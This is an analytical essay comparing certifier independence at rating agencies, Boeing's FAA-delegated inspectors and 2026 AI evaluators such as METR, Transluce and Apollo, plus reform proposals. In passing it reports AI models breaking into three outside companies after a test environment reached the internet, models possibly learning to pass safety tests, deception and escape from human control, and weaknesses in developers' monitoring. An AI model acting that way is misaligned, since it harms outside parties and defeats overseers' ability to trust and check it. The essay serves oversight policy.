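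Boeing's staff also knew which weeks were theirs, because the FAA had announced the schedule in advance. The agency described the arrangement as a way to free its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production, not as a test. But Boeing's inspectors could easily have guessed that the FAA would compare the results and that the company's chance of regaining full authority depended on them, so they had good reason to be especially strict during those months. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors working under the old system did not expect the repeat checks, so the researchers saw how they normally behaved.

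If Boeing had any control over when it presented an aircraft for inspection, it could have influenced whether the FAA or its own unit inspected it. There is no evidence that it did, but random assignment would have removed the doubt. Matching totals from the two sets of inspectors can mean that both were thorough or that both missed the same things. A stronger test would have had FAA inspectors re-examine a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing's unit had already passed.

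The FAA was also judging its own policy. In September 2025, before it had any results to compare, it said it was taking the step only because it was confident this could be done safely. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes its administrator, Bryan Bedford, as saying the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften requirements. Boeing was building more aircraft at the time, and *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency raised its monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 over the year. The finding may still be right, but outsiders have to rely on the word of an agency that needed its inspectors elsewhere.

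Even a perfect version of this comparison would provide little evidence about how Boeing's representatives judge new designs, because final inspectors check an aircraft against a design that the FAA has already approved. A 737 MAX built exactly to its approved design would still have had the original MCAS, and both sets of inspectors could have passed it without misjudging how Boeing had built it.

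The FAA made its comparison at final inspection, the stage where its managers think representatives are most likely to come under pressure. But an engineer who approves a new design has no such fixed standard to check against, and has to judge how quickly pilots will react, or which failures are too unlikely to worry about. The alternating weeks did not show the FAA how well Boeing's representatives were making such judgments on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two further versions whose designs it had still not approved in July 2026.

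### Advisers who believed their own slanted estimates

Unlike an auditor in Gujarat who knowingly reported a reading that was never taken, engineers and credit analysts who favour a client may not know that they are doing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

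*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this kind of sincere bias. In the first, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an investor considering buying into the company had hired them. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

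The difference is modest, but the experiment put little pressure on the auditors to favor their client. The cases were hypothetical, no client was going to pay or dismiss anyone, and the consent form had warned participants that the study was about auditor independence and bias. Because the cases had no clear answers, the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, and the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict. It shows only that the client's identity affected the auditors' professional judgments, even when the client was imaginary.

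The second experiment tested whether people believed their slanted judgments. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value, then gave an estimate that only the experimenters would see. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of accounting and finance professors had given the company.

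The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although agents who were merely exaggerating for their clients should have stopped in private to earn the bonus. The agents knew they were somewhat biased but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

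How the agents were paid made no clear difference to these private estimates. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small payment plus a chance at further business worth up to $10. Agents on a flat fee gained nothing from favouring their client, but their estimates were slanted too. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the private estimates were again slanted, whether or not the agents had met their clients.

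This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Only 56 participants in the second experiment were agents, or about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme. The sums were also tiny compared with a bank's business or an engineer's career. Pay also seems to have affected what the agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for further business simply endorsed the client's valuation, compared with about half of the others. When they suggested a change, they usually recommended a more extreme figure in the client's favour.

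The agents may also not have fully believed their private estimates. They may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients, and $3 may not have been enough to make them reconsider. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent, but reply that professionals who have taken a public position would feel the same pressure, probably more strongly. They consider the lack of any threat of punishment for fraud a more serious limitation. Fear of lawsuits could make real auditors more careful, though it would have less effect on those who did not realize they were biased.

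The agents' job was also to take a side, whereas a certifier is supposed to be neutral. The experiment therefore closely matches the situation of the Boeing representatives who had to approve technical proposals they had helped develop, but it matches that of rating analysts less well, because they were never formally the issuer's advocates.

### Sincere belief as evidence

The experiments weaken some of the evidence for honest error. Banks lost money on CDOs they had kept, which suggests that their bankers sincerely thought the securities were safe. But the bankers were selling the same products, and the sellers' agents in the experiment also sincerely overvalued what they were helping to sell. Better evidence comes from people with nothing to gain, such as the bank regulators who shared the agencies' optimism about house prices.

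The same caution applies to the Boeing representative who asked about repeated MCAS activation in 2016 and accepted colleagues' mistaken assurances. The messages contain no threat or deadline, which is still evidence of honest error, but weaker evidence because bias can arise without pressure. An engineer who identified with the MAX programme might have found a reassuring answer easier to believe than an FAA engineer would have. The experiments show that this is possible but can't establish whether it happened in this case.

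Sincere bias also affects which reforms are likely to work. Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat, where auditors could measure the true reading and see from the repeat checks how far off they had been. It did not remove the bias in the experiments, where the agents had to make a judgment without feedback beforehand. The larger bonuses in Gujarat may explain some of the difference. But approving a new aircraft design or rating a new kind of security is more like valuing a company than measuring smoke, and a certifier may wait years to learn whether the judgment was right. A bonus for accuracy would then come too late to correct much, and a flat fee from a neutral pool could leave the bias in place if certifiers still thought of the company they certify as their client.

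## Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators in 2026

Several organizations that examine leading AI developers take no money from them for the work, but all of them need a developer's permission to do it properly. Anyone can test a released model by using it as a customer would. But an evaluator needs access that only the developer can grant to test an unreleased model or find out how the developer trains and monitors its models. A developer can therefore reward or punish even an evaluator it doesn't pay, by granting or refusing access.

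In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that developers usually gave evaluators access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely saw, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some of the paper's many authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they probably knew such contracts at first hand. Developers and evaluators have since published enough about their agreements for readers to compare them.

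### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders can see the material and publish their conclusions.

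Anthropic itself chose METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Giving up the veto was a recent change. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review written under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic used neither right and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic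 and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

Under the terms of METR's next review, in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Readers would at least know that something important was missing. Investors before 2008 had no such protection when an issuer rejected a lower rating.

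METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR staff would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

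Friendship with a developer's staff does not show that METR has softened a finding. But refusing payment does not guarantee that an evaluator is free of sincere bias. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers paid a flat fee still slanted their estimates towards their client, and believed those estimates.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source existed yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on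 embedded evaluation* (2026). Because both firms are investing, the figure does not show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing its contract with Anthropic, which should make it easier to report unfavorable findings. Smith and Walter made much the same argument about S&P and Moody's, but they were too optimistic, partly because managers there were responsible for their own product's market share. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work for Anthropic, could face similar pressure even if the contract adds little to Accenture's revenue.

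Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters investigation, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. An organization that wants the same terms as METR may first have to earn Anthropic's trust, and it could do so by making its first report lenient.

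### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's agreements in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce offered less access than that. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

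Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot is six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce's staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

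OpenAI must also approve the individual staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but banks also had explanations when they asked Moody's to keep particular analysts off their deals. Transluce's announcement includes no promise to disclose which people OpenAI turned away.

Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, although Transluce can disclose when redactions have meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report, including any such results.

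Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

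This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections. It could also exclude the kind of evidence that mattered most on the 737 MAX, where colleagues raised concerns in conversations and emails that often went no further. Under the same rule, an evaluator embedded at Boeing who heard over lunch that a test pilot had reacted slowly in the simulator would need to find the simulator record or ask the company to confirm the story.

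METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than certification. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even if evaluators were banned from taking fees from the companies they evaluate, a company that might buy an evaluator could still influence it.

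OpenAI can also request delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of OpenAI's principles for assessors is that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. Delay is normal for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a released model deceives its users, because customers may rely on the model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally restrict staff moves between an evaluator and the company it examines.

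### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not depend on fees from developers, and developers cannot choose who runs them. However, both have tested unreleased models mainly under voluntary agreements, so a developer can still decide whether to admit their testers and which version of a model the testers see.

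Governments can also press a developer in ways METR can't, such as through purchasing, export controls and the threat of new laws. But a government that wants its country's AI industry to succeed may not welcome a damaging report either. FAA managers, who were paid by the government, sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

### When access is worth as much as a fee

An evaluator that earns no fee but wants to be invited back faces a trade-off like the one rating agencies face between a fee and their reputation. Suppose continued access to a developer is worth $10 million to the evaluator, in donations it can attract and research it can publish. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that access by 10 percentage points, the expected cost of writing it is $1 million. A purely self-interested evaluator would be as tempted to write a gentler report as if it were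 offered a $1 million fee to do so.

Evaluators who joined the field to prevent disasters are not purely self-interested, but their motives may make them value access more. Unlike a Moody's analyst who gave way to a bank, an evaluator can sincerely believe that their presence inside a company makes it safer, and conclude that one blunt paragraph is not worth the risk of losing access.

There are also very few developers to evaluate. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so METR would have lost a quarter of its subjects if one had withdrawn. The mortgage business was less concentrated, even though a dozen banks brought the rating agencies most of their deals.

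Developers also need evaluators. Few organizations have METR's skills, and Anthropic has publicly promised it access, so expelling it after a critical report would cause a scandal. By contrast, a bank could drop S&P from one mortgage deal without anyone outside noticing. The risk of scandal protects an evaluator that already has a public agreement, but not a stricter one that no developer has ever invited.

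### Requirements to hire an auditor

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The accord is a voluntary promise to the president, so a company that fails to hire an auditor in time does not break the law.

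A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. Compulsory audits prevent a developer from going without an auditor, but it can still shop for a lenient one unless the rules limit its choice. Demand guaranteed by law can also make auditors careless, as it seems to have done at Moody's after 1975.

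A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations, private bodies that certify AI developers. Weil (2026), a law professor, explains in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that certification would help a company defend itself in court without fully shielding it from liability. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under this kind of scheme, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. Weil argues that this arrangement recreates the conflict of interest that discredited the rating agencies.

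The comparison holds because a certificate that helps in court has value to the developer even if it is inaccurate, just as an investment-grade rating had value to investors who could not legally buy anything lower. Shopping for a lenient assessment could also do more damage with five verifiers than with three rating agencies. If a developer can see five honest assessments and use the most favourable, that assessment will be too lenient by an average of 1.16s, where s is the typical size of one verifier's error, compared with 0.85s for three.

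Connecticut can withdraw approval from a lenient verifier, but it must first recognize one. Weil points out that a government able to check verifiers' technical judgments would need verifiers less. The state could still catch careless work, such as a certificate based on tests that nobody ran, much as the repeat visits did in Gujarat.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest published record of one evaluator reviewing one developer. In each of five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk it had assessed was low or very low, but was much less satisfied with the company's evidence.

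In the first, METR (2025) worried that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in harmful ways that Anthropic's tests would miss, though METR thought this unlikely. In March 2026, METR (2026) called the risk from harmful actions by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) examined the risk from Claude automating research and development, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

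The October review, the harshest, covered the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They still thought the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that METR's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

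METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later and was based on much deeper access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

These reports show that METR does not approve everything it sees. Confidential information made METR more critical in October, though it can also make a certifier more generous, as Bonsall argued about S&P's switch to charging issuers. METR has also reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

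However, METR agreed that the risk was low, which was probably the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. Criticism of the evidence is uncomfortable, but a developer can answer it by promising a better report next time. A finding that the risk was high would have been much harder to deal with. METR has not yet made such a finding, though it had no reason to if the risk really was low.

### FrontierMath

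Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. Epoch did not initially disclose that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day.

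Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying, or that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept back a separate set and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the rest. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the contract had restricted disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors.

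Epoch clearly put its funder's interests first when it disclosed the funding late, because it had kept quiet under a contract with OpenAI. There is no comparable evidence that it skewed its scoring in OpenAI's favor. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 itself in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's headline figure. The scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Still, an evaluator trying to please its funder would have had little reason to publish the lower score.

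### Why a few cases settle so little

The five reviews in which METR agreed with Anthropic provide almost no evidence about whether METR defers to the company. Suppose an honest evaluator would agree 95% of the time when the risk is low, and a compliant one would agree every time. If the two were equally likely at the start, five agreements would raise the chance that the evaluator is compliant only to 56%. Even that overstates the evidence, because the five reviews concern one company and closely related models.

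Letting AI companies select their evaluators is a further problem. Anthropic chose METR and could have blocked publication of at least one of the five reviews. METR's account of how Anthropic behaved in October is reassuring about that review, but outsiders cannot know what a harsher evaluator would have written. Researchers could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bond, but OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different questions. METR and Apollo both look for misaligned behaviour, which may allow a limited comparison.

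Nobody can yet check whether AI evaluators' conclusions are right, whereas mortgage defaults showed within a few years whose forecasts had been right. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that developers do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. A model may also have learned in training to do well on the tests. Even if no catastrophe ever happens, an evaluator who called the risk low may have been wrong, because an event with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen.

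Honest mistakes by evaluators are at least as much of a worry as findings bent to suit the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and place the best current practice at the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The rating agencies similarly relied on loan data that arrangers supplied and nobody checked.

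The developer itself may not know the facts. In summer 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of this only because Anthropic chose to disclose it (*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, 2026). Before the discovery, even a fully independent evaluator would have missed the break-ins if it had relied on Anthropic's own incident reports.

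### Beside the rating agency and the Boeing engineer

| | Rating agency before 2008 | Authorized representative at Boeing | Unpaid AI evaluator, such as METR or Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can withhold | The fee and the next deal | Pay, promotion and the appointment itself | Access, now and for the next assessment |
| Who chooses the certifier | The issuer or arranger | Boeing, with minimal FAA involvement | The developer, which at OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff |
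| Where an unwelcome finding goes | To the issuer, who can drop the rating | To colleagues, and to the FAA if the representative reports it | To the developer, then to the public with redactions |
| What it costs the company | A smaller AAA tranche or fewer buyers | A delayed approval or delivery | Bad publicity |
| How outsiders can check the judgment | Defaults, over several years | Repeat inspections and accidents | No agreed method |

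Accenture is the closest match to a rating agency because it is an outside firm paid by the company it evaluates. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, but they resemble Boeing's representatives in that they work on the company's premises, rely on its employees for explanations and have to decide which concerns are worth raising. Unlike those representatives, they do not depend on the company for their salaries, and their job is to report to outsiders. An evaluator that must publish a report, and can disclose when the company has cut something important from it, would find it harder than a Boeing representative to stay silent without anyone noticing.

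Freedman and Hadfield argue that Boeing, unlike AI developers, would not be the only one to decide whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed verifiers for AI. The comparison overstates how independent aircraft certification is, since Boeing's own employees made many of the decisions on the MAX, but it is right about the final step. Boeing could not sell the MAX until the FAA approved the design, just as an issuer could not sell a tranche as AAA until an agency had rated it AAA.

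Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model. METR can publish a damning report on Anthropic, but Anthropic decides what to do next. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants where the regulator was prepared to act on the results. An equally honest AI evaluator could change very little if the developer is free to ignore it.

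## Proposals to separate AI auditors from developers' money

Most reformers would keep private auditors for AI developers, but they disagree about who should choose the auditor, who should pay, and what penalty the auditor should face for being wrong.

| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor loses by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a government list | The developer | Possibly its licence |
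| Compulsory liability insurance | The developer, among insurers | The developer, through its premium | Claims, up to the insurer's capital |
| Safeguards on ordinary audits | The developer | The developer or donors | Reputation or accreditation |
| Assigned auditors | An outside body | A pool of fees or levies | Future assignments, if someone checks the work |
| Public evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Public standing |

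### Licensed verifiers

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank. The government would set safety objectives and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those objectives. Dean Ball calls a similar idea "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Weil writes that supporters think legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that technical rules written into law would soon be outdated.

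The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees. OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's strictest rules cover developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report at least every six months.

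The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it, as an issuer before 2008 could suppress a low rating by declining to buy it. The developer could still sound out several verifiers before hiring one, and replace a strict one later. It would have reason to do so because the legal standard is whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and honest experts can disagree widely about that.

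Supporters rely on licensing and competition to keep verifiers strict. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if AI models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, which promotes the approach, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". King adds that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

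But a lenient verifier can also be fast, competent and cheap, so the competition King describes gives verifiers no reason to be strict. The only remaining reason is the risk of losing their licence. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million to a verifier, and $5 million of that comes from a client who will leave after a harsh report. A purely self-interested verifier will write the harsh report only if a lenient one would bring more than a 10% chance of losing the licence.

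Whether the chance is that high depends on the regulator's expertise, which Weil doubts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, lists the many rules that a single new under secretary would have to write. Supporters have a partial answer, since the under secretary could convene expert panels and order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for which an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year. Even with enough staff, Commerce would find it hard to prove that a sincere judgment was too generous.

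The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small verifier that had done careful work. But with this much protection, a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

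California has tried a weaker version. The first draft of its SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but the governor signed it on September 9 without either protection. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for verifiers. Verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and in court an audit is relevant but not conclusive.

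The rating agencies show how little a licence may achieve. The SEC's designation worked much like a licence, but issuers chose among the designated firms, and the ratings still failed. Tying the licence to results would have helped, but defaults revealed the bad ratings only after investors had bought the bonds. By then all three large agencies had made similar mistakes, and the SEC could hardly have withdrawn every major licence while the law still required ratings. A country with few AI verifiers could face the same problem.

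The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would have been more useful at Boeing. Under the bill, a verifier's responsible official would have to certify that each report omits nothing material, whereas no specific rule required Boeing's representatives to tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow reaction. A verifier would also have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. An honest finding would therefore carry some force, unlike one from today's voluntary evaluations.

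### Insurers that pay for the harm

Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would either assess them itself or hire an independent firm. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could also require developers to fix problems to keep their coverage. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models are safe.

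Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil argues that the arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they demand safe products. A rogue AI model, however, might harm people who never bought anything from its developer.

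This explanation is incomplete, because customers' demand for safety has an effect only if they can tell which products are safe. Investors in AAA tranches bore the losses themselves, yet their demand for safety did not keep the rating agencies honest. The investors could not easily check a rating, and many needed one to satisfy a regulator.

Insurance mainly addresses shopping and bending. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, so a fair premium, ignoring expenses, is $50 million. If several insurers make honest estimates, the developer will tend to buy from whichever underestimates the risk most, say one that charges $30 million. Rating shopping has the same selection effect, but this insurer loses an average of $20 million a year by underestimating the risk. It therefore has a reason to correct its estimate, which a rating agency paid by the issuer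 lacked.

However, that insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses throughout and seem more competent than a rival who charged $50 million and lost the client. Weil accepts that making insurers bear the risk is not enough unless they also have adequate capital and rules leave the developer with some of the loss.

Sceptics also ask how insurers could price a risk with no history of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they are uncertain about a risk, which would reward developers for making their models easier to assess. Annual policies would also let insurers reassess a developer after a large new training run or a change in how it releases its models.

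Weil admits that catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover are a harder problem. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI model had a 0.1% chance of causing that much harm in a year, the expected harm would be $16 billion. An insurer with $10 billion in capital could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be only $10 million. It could therefore make a profit while charging a premium that covered less than 0.1% of the expected harm.

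Weil suggests several remedies. Every leading developer could owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear operators do in the United States. The government could share extreme losses, courts could award punitive damages after near misses, and the law could require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. Weil also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, reduce the largest risks too. This is plausible for precautions that reduce both kinds of risk, but a developer would still have little reason to pay for one that matters only in a catastrophe.

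Making rating agencies pay part of the losses on bonds they rated AAA would have discouraged S&P from delaying a stricter model to protect its market share. It would have done less to prevent the widely shared mistake about house prices. The banks that kept senior CDO tranches and the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on such tranches, had their own money at stake and still misjudged them. AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008.

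The benefit of insurance is less clear for the 737 MAX. Boeing already stood to lose a great deal from a crash, yet its senior managers did not hear about every hazard. Weil notes that insurers have long made aviation coverage conditional on airworthiness, but an insurer that accepts the FAA's certificate adds no independent check. An insurer that did its own engineering analysis might have helped most after the first crash, when it would have had a strong reason to demand changes to MCAS to avoid paying for a second crash.

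### Safeguards on ordinary audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards that developers and auditors could adopt without waiting for a new law. Its many authors include Ball and Weil, who favour rival systems, but not every author endorses every recommendation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting and observe cooling-off periods when staff move to or from a developer. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they examine. Payment should not depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work.

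Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, a client's share of a firm's annual fees usually raises concern at 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. The White House agreement on outside auditors includes only six companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could find clients elsewhere.

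Standard contract terms would stop a developer from choosing the auditor that asks for the least access. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Under current agreements, an evaluator may be able to disclose a refusal but has no agreed way to count it against the developer, and this proposal would provide one. Even with standard terms, a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor.

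The main practical objection to strict independence rules is that AI has too few experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at organizations dedicated to testing the safety of advanced AI, and many experts own shares in developers. They propose letting recent employees of developers do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. That seems a sensible compromise, but the lead auditor must know enough to notice a biased technical finding.

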